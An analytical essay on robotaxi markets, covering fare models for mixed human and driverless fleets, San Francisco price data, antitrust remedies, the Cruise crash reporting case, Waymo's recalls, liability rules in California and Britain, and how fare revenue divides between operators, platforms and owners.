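### Why cheaper cars can lead to higher fares

*Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) models a city with uncertain demand, a robotaxi fleet of fixed size, and human drivers who work when the pay is good enough. The robotaxis may share a dispatch platform with the drivers or have their own, and they may belong to one supplier or to many competing ones.

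Riders pay the same fare whoever drives. Drivers stay only if the fare makes up for the time they spend without a passenger, so

fare = w / u,

where w is the hourly pay that the last driver needs and u is the share of time that drivers have a passenger aboard. The fare here is per hour of passenger time.

The density effect determines u. Lian and van Ryzin show in the paper's online appendix that serving d rides an hour takes at least

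n = ã·d^(1/(1+r)) + t·d

vehicles. Here t is the length of a trip in hours, r measures how quickly pickups shorten as idle cars are added, and ã is a constant for the city. The first term counts idle cars and cars on their way to a pickup. It grows more slowly than the number of rides, so drivers who serve more rides are busier.

Suppose a city covers 100 square kilometers and cars average 20 km an hour. Idle cars are scattered at random, so r is 0.5. With 20-minute trips, the formula becomes n = 0.75·d^(2/3) + d/3. At 1,000 rides an hour, the city needs 408 drivers, who have a passenger 82 percent of the time. The table shows what happens when a robotaxi company opens with its own app and takes some of those rides.

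| Rides an hour left for drivers | Drivers' time with a passenger | Fare if every driver needs $30 an hour | Fare if the first driver needs $25 and the 408th needs $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82% | $12.25 | $12.25 |
| 343 | 76% | $13.21 | $11.83 |
| 125 | 69% | $14.50 | $12.44 |
| 27 | 57% | $17.50 | $14.70 |

As a robotaxi company grows and human drivers leave, the remaining drivers are farther from their riders and wait longer between trips, so they need a higher fare. The company can charge that fare too, so its own growth raises what it earns on each ride. While drivers remain, a company with a monopoly on robotaxis therefore sends out either every car it has or as many as it can without pushing out the last drivers. If it serves the city alone, it carries fewer riders than drivers would have and charges a higher fare.

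The last column shows the opposing effect: when the company needs fewer drivers, those who want the most pay drop out, which lowers the fare. Lian and van Ryzin's result therefore requires a very elastic supply of drivers. By their formula, the fare in this city exceeds $12.25 for every size of robotaxi fleet only if the 408th driver needs less than about 7 percent more pay than the first. In a sparser city with 27 rides an hour, the limit is 20 percent. Hall cites evidence that drivers' supply is highly elastic, but 7 percent is still a strict limit. Fares are more likely to rise in smaller markets, or after robotaxis have already taken most of the rides.

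Under the same condition, fares are higher than they would be with human drivers alone, even if robotaxi suppliers compete. This holds as long as both robotaxis and human drivers are on the road, because the drivers still have too few riders.

On a common platform, one app sends the nearest car, whether a person or software drives it, so drivers and robotaxis are busy for the same share of the time. Suppose robotaxis supply half of the 408 cars and drivers need between $25 and $30. The 204th driver needs $27.50, so the fare falls to about $11.20. Competing suppliers would cut the fare further, because they keep buying cars until each one only covers its cost, while a monopolist stops when another car would lower the earnings of those it already has.

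| | One robotaxi supplier | Competing suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Common platform | Lower fares than with drivers alone | Lower still |
| Separate platforms | Can be higher than with drivers alone | Can be higher while drivers remain |

In these equations drivers receive the whole fare, but a real platform takes a commission. A 20 percent commission would raise the $12.25 fare to $15.31. A 30 percent commission would raise it to $17.50, which is as much as riders in the example pay when a separate robotaxi service has taken nearly all the rides from drivers. A common platform guarantees lower fares only if something stops it from raising its commission.

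*Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits* (2026), the Eno Center for Transportation's summary of a Lyft-funded paper by Truslow and Higgins, lists lower prices among the benefits of mixing drivers and robotaxis on one platform. Lian and van Ryzin's model supports that only if the platform can't set its own commission freely. Van Ryzin works at Amazon, whose subsidiary Zoox uses its own app, so the result doesn't obviously favor Amazon.

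### A platform against an integrated fleet

In Lian and van Ryzin's model city, the platform makes no profit that a rival could compete away. In *Evolution of Ride Services*, Noh, Tunca and Xu study competition between two profit-seeking companies, a ride-hailing platform such as Uber and a company such as Waymo that owns its robotaxis. In many larger markets, the platform has higher fares, a larger market share, higher profits and shorter waits than its rival, even if its costs are higher.

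According to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026), Uber has two advantages over robotaxi companies. It can attract more drivers within days by taking a smaller commission, while a robotaxi company has to buy cars. A price war costs Uber revenue but doesn't leave it with an expensive fleet to pay for.

Tunca expects fares to fall when a robotaxi company enters, because it prices low to attract riders and the platform has to respond. But lower fares attract more riders, so everyone waits longer. If riders are impatient and the robotaxis are expensive, society can end up worse off despite the added competition.

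The two models give opposite forecasts for fares because they make different assumptions about how far current fares exceed what drivers need. If Uber and Lyft already charge well above that level, a new rival can force them to give up some of the excess. If competition has already removed most of it, a separate fleet mainly leaves drivers with fewer riders. Uber's commission is about 20 percent, and Uber pays its own costs out of that, so a rival could compete away some of it but not a great deal.

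Putting human-driven cars and robotaxis on one app creates a conflict over who gets the rides. Freund, Lobel and Zhao compare four arrangements in *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*: an open platform to which drivers and a robotaxi supplier both bring cars, a robotaxi-only platform that the supplier runs, a platform that leases robotaxis, and a single company that does everything. In every arrangement with drivers, the platform has to give them enough rides to keep them from leaving, so robotaxis may sit idle.

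The supplier foresees this. By the earlier estimates, a $75,000 car needs about 13 rides a day at a $9 fare to break even. If the supplier expects the platform to send the car only ten, it won't buy one. Freund and colleagues find that an open platform can perform arbitrarily worse than a single company for this reason. If the platform commits to using the robotaxis a certain amount, this problem goes away, and the open platform does better than either leasing or a robotaxi-only service.

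### Fares in San Francisco

Obi, an app that compares ride prices, has published three rounds of San Francisco fares. Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* gives the averages for the first two. The spring 2026 averages below are calculated from the percentage changes since December that Obi (2026) published in April.

| Average fare | April 2025 | Late November 2025 to January 1, 2026 | March 1 to April 14, 2026 |
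|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | about $23.20 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | about $18.30 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | about $17.30 |
| Waymo's premium over Uber | 31% | 13% | 27% |
| Waymo's premium over Lyft | 41% | 27% | 34% |

Tesla's median fare in Obi's (2026) winter study was $7.39, compared with $12.99 for Lyft, $14.94 for Uber and $17.25 for Waymo. By spring Tesla's average fare had risen 41 percent but was still about half of Waymo's.

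Waymo's winter price cut looks like a response to Tesla, which had started carrying riders in the Bay Area the previous summer, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). But Waymo's average price then rose 18 percent while Tesla was still operating there and charging less. Tesla was probably too small to have much effect on Waymo's fares. Sherwood News' *Tesla’s Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* counted just over 100 Tesla robotaxis in the area during the winter study. A cheaper rival limits fares only if it can carry the riders who would switch, and Tesla's long waits suggest it couldn't.

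Uber's and Lyft's higher average fares fit Lian and van Ryzin's account of separate platforms, as does the unusually fast drop in drivers' trips per hour in San Francisco. But the fares are weak evidence for it. Obi's winter study covered the holidays, and its spring study used customers' actual searches instead of simulated requests. Obi says Uber's and Lyft's prices per mile fell slightly after December, and that their averages rose because they carry more of the long trips. Fares could also have risen for other reasons. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* reports that Uber's platform fees rose 14 percent in a year and Lyft's 26 percent, that riders booked more premium trips, and that driver pay reached a seven-year high.

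A better test would compare San Francisco, where riders book Waymo through its own app, with Austin and Atlanta, where they book it through Uber. If separate apps push fares up, fares for human-driven rides should have risen more in San Francisco since Waymo arrived, after adjusting for local wages and trip lengths.

Waymo's share of San Francisco rides grew quickly. According to Donnelly's *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco* (2025), Uber had 66 percent and Lyft 34 percent in August 2023. By the end of 2024, Uber had 55 percent, and Lyft and Waymo had 22 percent each. The Herfindahl index for all ride-hailing therefore fell from 5,512 to 3,993. By June 2025 Waymo had 27 percent, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025), though Truslow and Higgins put its share that month at 20.5 percent. Waymo had only about 14 percent of card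 spending in January 2025, according to Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025*. Donnelly's end-of-2024 figure is higher partly because it counts only rides that start and end inside Waymo's service area, which then excluded the airport.

Average fares rose even though the market became less concentrated. This may be partly because Waymo's rides don't replace Uber's one for one. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed established Uber riders from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Those who took up Waymo cut their Uber trips at nearly the same rate as those who didn't, and their total rides grew 11 percent. The sample has only 268 Waymo adopters, who were unusually heavy users, but the result suggests that some riders treat Waymo as a different product. In Obi's spring 2025 survey, 70 percent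 of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, even though it had the longest waits. A company can charge more without having a monopoly if riders prefer it for reasons other than price.

### What fares show while operators lose money

Tesla's San Francisco robotaxis still had a safety driver in the car when Obi collected the fare data. If the driver cost $25 an hour and the car gave two rides an hour, the driver alone cost $12.50 a ride, well above the $7.39 median fare. The fare reflects how much money Tesla was willing to lose to attract riders.

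Waymo's fares are closer to a commercial price, but they don't cover its costs either. Asplund estimates in *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026. That is less than the interest on its October loan, about $463 million a year on the earlier assumption. Doubling every fare that month without losing any riders would have added $355 million a year, a small fraction of the $4.4 billion that Alphabet's group of smaller ventures lost in 2024. Waymo therefore has to spread its costs over many more rides whatever it charges, which for now gives it a reason to keep fares low enough to fill new cars.

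Current fares show what some riders will pay. Waymo has sold millions of rides at a premium, so it could probably keep fares near Uber's for years after its own costs fall below that level. Riders would then gain little from the cheaper technology, even though no operator had raised fares. The gap between Waymo's fares and its costs would show whether this was happening, but no operator publishes that figure.

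An operator could also use low fares to drive out competitors and charge more later. This works only if the competitors stay away, and a human driver with a car can return to work within a day. But drivers in the invented city might not return, because the first few back would together serve 27 rides an hour and be busy only 57 percent of the time. They would need $17.50 for a ride that cost $12.25 when drivers had the city to themselves, so robotaxi fares could rise to nearly $17.50 before drivers came back.

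### Remedies

Open dispatch could mean requiring a platform to accept any qualified fleet on equal terms, or requiring a fleet such as Waymo's to offer its cars on other companies' apps. Lian and van Ryzin's results support both rules, because either would put more drivers and robotaxis on one platform.

A rule that pushed robotaxi fleets onto other companies' apps would have a large drawback now. The obvious app for Waymo's cars is Uber's, which already had more than half of San Francisco's rides. With those cars on its app, Uber could raise its commission. Uber, which would benefit from such a rule, has been lobbying on robotaxi policy and has published a white paper on it, which a column in Jewish World Review criticizes. The rule would also give Waymo and Tesla less reason to build their own apps, which are the main new competition that Uber and Lyft have faced.

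A cap on commissions could go with the rule. Hall describes proposals to limit the gap between what the rider pays and what the driver receives. The limit has to be in dollars, because a platform with a 20 percent cap can earn more by raising fares. With a $3 cap it earns $3 on a ride whatever the fare, so it can increase its profit only by serving more rides. The cap has to include extra fees, or the platform will shift its charges into them. It could also cover fleets that list their cars on another company's app. But it can't limit a company that owns its cars and sells its own rides, because there is no payment to a driver or supplier to compare with the fare.

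A milder rule would make every operator publish its fares and waiting times so that comparison apps could show them. This wouldn't shorten pickups, because each app would still send only its own cars. It would make comparing easier for the 84 percent of New Yorkers who check only one app, and it would cost operators little. Fossett, Luca and Xu estimate that New York riders lose about $300 million a year by not comparing. That figure may overstate the rule's benefit, since companies that can easily see each other's fares can also match increases.

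**Limits on exclusive deals** would matter most for Uber's partners. Riders will be able to book the Lucid robotaxi only through Uber, and if most partners accepted similar terms, a smaller app would have trouble finding any robotaxis. Uber's usual defense would be that a partner won't buy thousands of cars without some assurance of rides. Freund and colleagues' work shows that this concern is real, but a guaranteed minimum number of rides per car would address it and still let the car serve Lyft when Uber has no use for it. Regulators could allow such guarantees but limit exclusivity to a short period after a service opens. Of the remedies for fares, limiting exclusivity has the best ratio of likely benefit to risk.

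**Merger control** works well against the most obvious threat, a merger between large operators. Based on market shares at the end of 2024, a merger of Uber and Waymo would add 2 × 55 × 22 = 2,420 points to San Francisco's concentration index, and a merger of Lyft and Waymo would add 968. Both increases are far above 100 points, the level at which American authorities presume harm in a highly concentrated market.

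The presumption is much less useful against purchases of small developers. If Uber bought a robotaxi developer with 1 percent of the city's rides, the index would rise by 110 points. It would rise by 99 if the developer had 0.9 percent, and not at all if the developer had yet to carry a paying rider. Yet a developer with no riders might have become the rival that kept Uber's fares down. Authorities can still challenge such a purchase, but they would have to show what the developer was likely to become, which is harder than calculating the index. Minority stakes like Uber's raise the same difficulty, because Uber can gain influence over a developer's plans without buying the company.

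Merger rules also don't apply to a company that grows without buying competitors. Waymo went from nothing to more than a fifth of San Francisco's rides that way, and American antitrust law generally doesn't stop a company from charging high prices in a market it has won by growing. If a single fleet outlasted its rivals and the human drivers, a city's remaining option would be to limit fares directly, as many cities have long done for taxis.

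## Is a large fleet operator easier or harder to hold to account?

When a city relies on two or three robotaxi companies, those companies affect safety as well as fares. If a driverless car hurts someone, somebody has to find out what happened, make the right party pay and prevent a repeat. It isn't obvious whether that is easier with one company that owns 4,000 cars or with 4,000 separate owners.

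A large operator may be easier to hold to account, partly because it can pay larger claims. California lets people drive with $30,000 of insurance for each person they injure, but a company must show that it can pay $5 million before it may run driverless cars there. A large operator also records its trips, holds a permit that the state can suspend, and can correct a fault in thousands of cars with one software update.

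On the other hand, cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake. A city may hesitate to suspend a company that carries a fifth of its ride-hailing passengers. The company can also afford lobbyists, and after a crash it holds most of the evidence.

### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

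The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, on a video call. They didn't mention the dragging, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging didn't play. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by then, according to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate.

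According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise sent the agency the full video that same day, then left the dragging out of both its written report and its October 11 follow-up. Cruise first described the dragging in a federal report on November 3, ten days after California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had stopped it from running cars without a driver. The DMV acted after claims that Cruise had paused the video before the dragging, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

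Three authorities then penalized Cruise for what it had left out:

| Date | Authority | Fine | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | $112,500 | Collision reports to the CPUC |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1,500,000 | Two years of regular reports on its cars, software and traffic violations |
| November 2024 | Department of Justice | $500,000 | Three years of compliance reports, with prosecution if Cruise broke the agreement |

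Cruise had offered the CPUC $75,000. A CPUC ruling required it to explain why it shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story from the commission. Cruise eventually paid the resulting $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the most the commission could impose.

The fines total $2.1 million, about 0.02 percent of the more than $10 billion that General Motors spent on Cruise. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). It never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, and General Motors closed the service 14 months after the crash.

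The injured woman was also better off with a company to sue. The driver who hit her first fled, while Cruise settled with her, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million.

The Cruise case is good evidence that controlling one permit gives a regulator real power over a fleet, but much weaker evidence that good records make a company accountable. NHTSA had the full video on October 3, yet Cruise's written reports still left out the worst part of the crash for the next month.

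### Five recalls in a year

Waymo has filed at least five recalls since December 2025, each covering most or all of its fleet at the time.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing | Software update, November 5–17 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but didn't always stop | Temporary limits by April 20 |
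| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Freeway pause, then an update, June 16–29 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Freeway pause, with no final fix yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand | Software update before the recall |

The flood recall best fits the argument for large fleets. It came after an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road on April 20, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). Every affected car had an interim update by the end of that day. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* attributes the speed to Waymo owning the cars, which meant it had no customers to notify.

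The school-bus recall is the best example of a single software change that put a fault in every car. Waymo's cars already had a long-standing feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new software, a car waiting for a stopped school bus could wrongly register as blocking the bus and drive on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

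Waymo finished installing the correction about two months after the faulty release reached most of its fleet. In the meantime, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The district said violations continued after the update.

Waymo's problems in construction zones have been harder to fix. Six Waymos drove past closure signs into freeway work zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and on May 18 seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo paused freeway driving and changed the software to recognize construction zones better and slow down in them.

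In its defense, Waymo said its cars safely drive through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). At that rate, the 13 incidents between April 11 and May 18 come to about one for every 29,000 passages. The failure rate on freeways must have been higher, because most of those passages were probably on ordinary streets.

The problem returned when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo updated the software on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three days later three more drove into lanes marked off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Nobody was hurt in any of the 11 incidents.

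On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety." In one of the incidents behind the decision, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The ban covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its permit for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

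The California DMV has authority only within the state, but Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo must now show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

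### A fault in every car

Sharing software doesn't necessarily cause more incidents. Suppose a fault causes λ incidents per million miles, and a fleet drives M million miles a day. If the developer needs k incidents to recognize the fault and then T days to fix it, the total number of incidents is about

k + λMT.

Waymo's California cars drove about 0.36 million miles a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a fault caused one incident per million miles, Waymo would see five in two weeks. If the fix took another two weeks, the total would be about ten.

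If ten developers instead split the same miles, and each has a similar fault in its own software, each needs more than four months to see five incidents, and together they have about 55 before the last fault is fixed. A large fleet finds rare faults sooner and puts fewer people at risk. This advantage comes from the number of cars on one driving system, so it would be the same if thousands of people owned the cars.

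The formula also shows why T matters so much for a large fleet. A company can cut T almost to zero by keeping its cars away from the hazard until the software is ready, as Waymo did with floods. On freeways last fall, Waymo kept its cars driving while the eight incidents occurred. Waymo has more reason than the public to keep driving while it waits for a software fix, because it loses fares when its cars stop.

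Averages also don't show how bad a single day can be. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

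If ten driving systems had been operating in the city, some would probably have handled dark traffic signals better than others, but the mayor would have had to call ten chief executives.

### Stopping a fleet that a city relies on

Suspending Cruise in 2023 caused little disruption in San Francisco. Cruise had 950 cars nationwide, and riders could still take a Waymo, an Uber or a Lyft. Waymo is much larger now, and it runs every robotaxi in Arizona. Fully suspending it there would leave riders with no robotaxis, though they could still call a human driver.

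The DMV treated Waymo more gently than Cruise, but it is hard to tell whether size was a reason. Waymo's freeway incidents injured nobody, and the DMV hasn't accused it of hiding them. The DMV also had more options with Waymo. Until April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, but its new rules also let it cut a company's fleet, hours or territory, keep the company's cars off certain types of road, or require a human in the car. The DMV's response to a serious injury caused by a fault that Waymo already knew about would be a better test.

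Lobbying is also hard to separate from size. In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo sell rides around the clock throughout San Francisco, over the objections of city officials. One of the three commissioners who voted for it had been a lawyer at Cruise. Within days, Cruise cars were blocking emergency crews and one had collided with a fire truck. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

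Neither company had a large fleet at the time, so any influence came from their parents' money and connections. Small owners can lobby effectively too. American car dealers, mostly independent businesses, have won laws in many states that restrict direct sales to the public by manufacturers such as Tesla.

### Who answers for a car with no driver?

Traffic law is written for human drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to.

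**Britain** has the clearest rules on paper about who is responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorizes vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Each must have an "authorised self-driving entity," usually the carmaker or the software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. A person aboard who is able to take over can't be prosecuted for the car's driving but must still keep it insured and roadworthy. If nobody aboard is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the trip. One company can be both the entity and the operator, as Waymo would be if it ran its own cars.

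The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the government or give it false information, with heavier penalties when the offense is linked to a death or serious injury. It covers conduct like Cruise's omission.

An older British law, from 2018, lets a crash victim claim compensation from the car's insurer, which can then recover the money from the manufacturer if the software was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect in software that only the manufacturer fully understands.

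Most of this system isn't operating yet. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. It brought forward permits for pilot passenger services, which it planned to start from spring 2026.

In 2026, California police gained the power to issue a "notice of noncompliance", a substitute for a traffic ticket, to the company when they see its driverless car break a traffic law. The officer can leave the notice with the car's registration papers. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as dangerous. The DMV can then ask for video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

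The California State Assembly points out two weaknesses in the notice. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the company to report its own violation. The notice also carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their license. The notice may be most useful as evidence when the DMV considers restricting the company's permit.

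The emergency rules are stricter. Since July 1, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. They must also clear their cars from an area within two minutes when officials tell them to, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company that doesn't comply.

Federal law deals mainly with defects and crash reports, while courts decide who pays for an injury, mostly under state law. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving their driving systems. In 2023 Cruise had one day to file its first report, but in June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline to five days for serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to a hospital, hit a pedestrian or set off an airbag. Companies report less serious crashes monthly if the damage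 exceeds $1,000.

NHTSA's crash-reporting requirement was still in force in June 2026. California's DMV now requires the same reports and will keep requiring them if NHTSA stops.

### What the collision data leave out

Waymo reported 201 collisions to the CPUC for the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, according to Hubbard. Its rate fell from about 10.4 to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters available. The CPUC counts any contact as a collision, however minor and whoever caused it, including when another driver taps the bumper of a Waymo waiting at a red light. Human drivers don't report most such bumps, so there is no fair human rate to compare with Waymo's.

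Companies reported 927 crashes to the federal government in the 12 months before June 2026. Since reporting began in 2021, they have reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths. Of the injury crashes, 183 were minor and seven were serious. These totals cover all companies and include crashes that other drivers caused.

Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause an injury. A large fleet makes claims like these easier to check. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so average drivers would be involved in two or three fatal crashes over the 200 million miles that Waymo has driven. That is barely enough to compare death rates. If ten companies had driven 20 million miles each, none would have enough data to do so, though they could still compare rates of minor crashes.

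Anyone checking the figures depends partly on what the companies choose to disclose. NHTSA lets them ask it to withhold three parts of a crash report as confidential business information:

- the version of the driving system,
- whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for,
- the written account of the crash.

Cruise's written account of a crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. If a company withholds such an account from the public, NHTSA can still read it, but reporters, researchers and injured people can't easily check it against other evidence. In 2025 Tesla withheld the accounts of its robotaxi crashes in Austin, while Waymo's were public.

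State records have gaps too. The CPUC's public files omit the number of Waymo trips in each neighborhood, so outsiders can't work out where its cars crash most often per ride. In 2022 Waymo won a court order that kept parts of its DMV permit application secret on the ground that they contained trade secrets.

Until this year, the DMV didn't collect figures on cars that stopped in traffic and couldn't continue. It learned of them from news reports and social media. Companies must now report how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars stopped at once. If that rule had applied during the San Francisco blackout, the state could have compared Waymo's cars with other companies' without relying on 911 calls.

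### When a household owns the car

Tesla requires Cybercab buyers to get their own insurance, although its software does all the driving. Muller reports that it is unclear which insurers will cover the car, or how Tesla and the owner would divide liability after a crash.

Suppose a Cybercab hits a cyclist while its owner is riding in it. The cyclist may sue the owner, who had no way to steer or brake, but the owner's insurance may fall far short of the medical bills. To recover more, the cyclist would have to show that Tesla's software was defective, and Tesla would hold most of the evidence. If a Waymo hits the cyclist, the same company owns the car, drives it and holds the records, so at least it is clear whom to sue.

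Injured people can win against Tesla, but it can take years. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed one person and badly injured another. The driver had been using Tesla's Autopilot, which requires a human to pay attention. Tesla had said it couldn't find important data from the car, so the plaintiffs' own expert had to recover it from the car's computer. Tesla contested the verdict.

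Private ownership matters less for preventing the next crash. Tesla can update a household's Cybercab remotely or stop it from entering an area, just as Waymo can with its own cars. Federal recall and crash-reporting rules also apply to the maker of the driving system, whoever owns the vehicle. State permits are less reliable as a safeguard. Texas exempts personal use from authorization, so it would have no permit to suspend if household Cybercabs started driving into construction zones.

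Carmakers could remove much of the uncertainty by accepting liability whenever their software is driving, as Volvo promised to do in 2015. Legislators could also require them to do so, or copy Britain's rule that the insurer pays the victim first and then pursues the manufacturer. The British rule would help an injured cyclist most, but it still depends on an insurer being willing to cover the car, and the owner would pay the premium despite having no control over how the car drives.

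## Who receives the money that drivers used to earn?

A robotaxi company still has to pay for insurance, which is a large cost of every ride, but it saves nearly all of the driver's pay, which is larger. Who keeps the saving depends mostly on which party the others can't replace, and much less on who legally owns the car.

### Where a human-driven fare goes

Uber's riders paid an average of $24.62 a trip in the second quarter of 2026, of which Uber's fee was $5.30, according to Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*, which draws on drivers' trip records. Insurance takes another 21 percent of what riders pay, according to Gridwise's *The 2026 Insurance Fees Report* (2026). That leaves the driver $14.15 before the cost of running the car.

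Fuel took 17.4 percent of drivers' gross hourly earnings in the first quarter, up from 13.2 percent before gas prices jumped, according to Gridwise's *The 2026 Gas Report* (2026). Other expenses are harder to estimate. HR&Advisors' *Uber Rideshare Driver Earnings and Benchmarking Study* (2025) puts drivers' total costs in Chicago, Philadelphia and Portland at 22 to 25 percent of gross earnings in 2024. If fuel was about 13 points of that, wear, extra insurance and phone data took about 10 percent of gross earnings.

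| Part of an average Uber fare | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's fee | $5.30 | 22% |
| Insurance | $5.17 | 21% |
| Fuel | $2.46 | 10% |
| Wear on the car and small extras | $1.42 | 6% |
| Driver's take-home pay | $10.27 | 42% |
| Total | $24.62 | 100% |

The estimate of the driver's take-home pay is rough. Using Gridwise's average gross pay of $15.78 a trip for Uber and Lyft drivers combined would raise it to about $11.50. Local taxes and airport fees, which are not listed separately here, would lower it.

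The insurance figure is disputed. In 2025 Uber's head of public policy told California legislators that 45 percent of every fare in Los Angeles County went to government-mandated insurance. Consumer Watchdog (2026) objects that Uber funds most of that insurance itself and has a $12.5 billion reserve. A company that insures itself keeps whatever it doesn't pay out in claims, so Uber may keep some of the $5.17. But injury claims can take years to settle, so the size of the reserve doesn't show how much Uber will keep.

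Hourly pay is in dispute too. HR&A Advisors, whom Uber hired for the study, calculate that drivers in the three cities cleared $21.29 to $23.01 an hour. *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (2024), a University of California, Berkeley study of January 2022 data, found that typical drivers earned less than the minimum wage in every area it covered, including Chicago. HR&A's estimate includes tips, which the Berkeley estimate for passenger drivers excludes. HR&A leave out waiting time that doesn't end in a ride. They also leave out most of the fixed costs of owning a car, because they assume that drivers would own one anyway.

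That assumption is reasonable for someone who drives the family car 14 hours a week, the average for part-time drivers in Chicago, but much less so for a full-time driver. A new car's fixed costs are about $8,000 a year, and counting all of them would lower a full-time Chicago driver's hourly pay by as much as $3.50.

### The same ride without a driver

Waymo charged about $20 for a robotaxi ride in San Francisco in 2025. A $75,000 car that gives 24 rides a day costs $1.71 a ride, including a 9 percent return for whoever financed it. Insurance at $6,000 a year adds 68 cents, and electricity, cleaning, repairs and remote help add $2. The total is $4.39 a ride, based on the cost estimates used for small owners, which leaves $15.61 of a $20 fare.

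If one company does everything, as Waymo does in San Francisco, it keeps the $15.61. If private owners buy the cars, rent the driving system and find riders through a platform, the most the developer can charge per ride is

L = p·(1 − c) − (K·a + I)/(365·r) − v,

where p is the fare, c the platform's commission, K·a the yearly cost of the car, I the yearly insurance, r the number of rides a day and v the running cost of a ride. With a 20 percent commission, L is $11.61. At any higher price the owner would do better to put the money elsewhere.

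In a third arrangement, a city owns the cars and runs its own app. The city avoids the commission but still needs a driving system. If only one system is available, and neither the city nor the system's supplier can earn anything without the other, they might split the $15.61 evenly.

| Who gets what from a $20 fare | One company | Private owners | City-owned fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, insurance and running costs | $4.39 | $4.39 | $4.39 |
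| Dispatch platform | – | $4.00 | – |
| Developer of the driving system | $15.61 | $11.61 | $7.81 |
| City | – | – | $7.80 |

Private owners receive little of each fare. Their return is already counted in the cost of the car and comes to about 48 cents a ride. If a city transferred ownership of every robotaxi from one company to 1,000 families, the families would share that 48 cents of each $20 fare and bear the loss if the cars lost value early.

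Tesla's terms fit this account. Its $299 monthly fee would come to about 41 cents a ride on a busy robotaxi, leaving the owner nearly all of the $11.61. But Tesla doesn't let households carry paying riders for that fee, and the form it sent to businesses proposed splitting the revenue.

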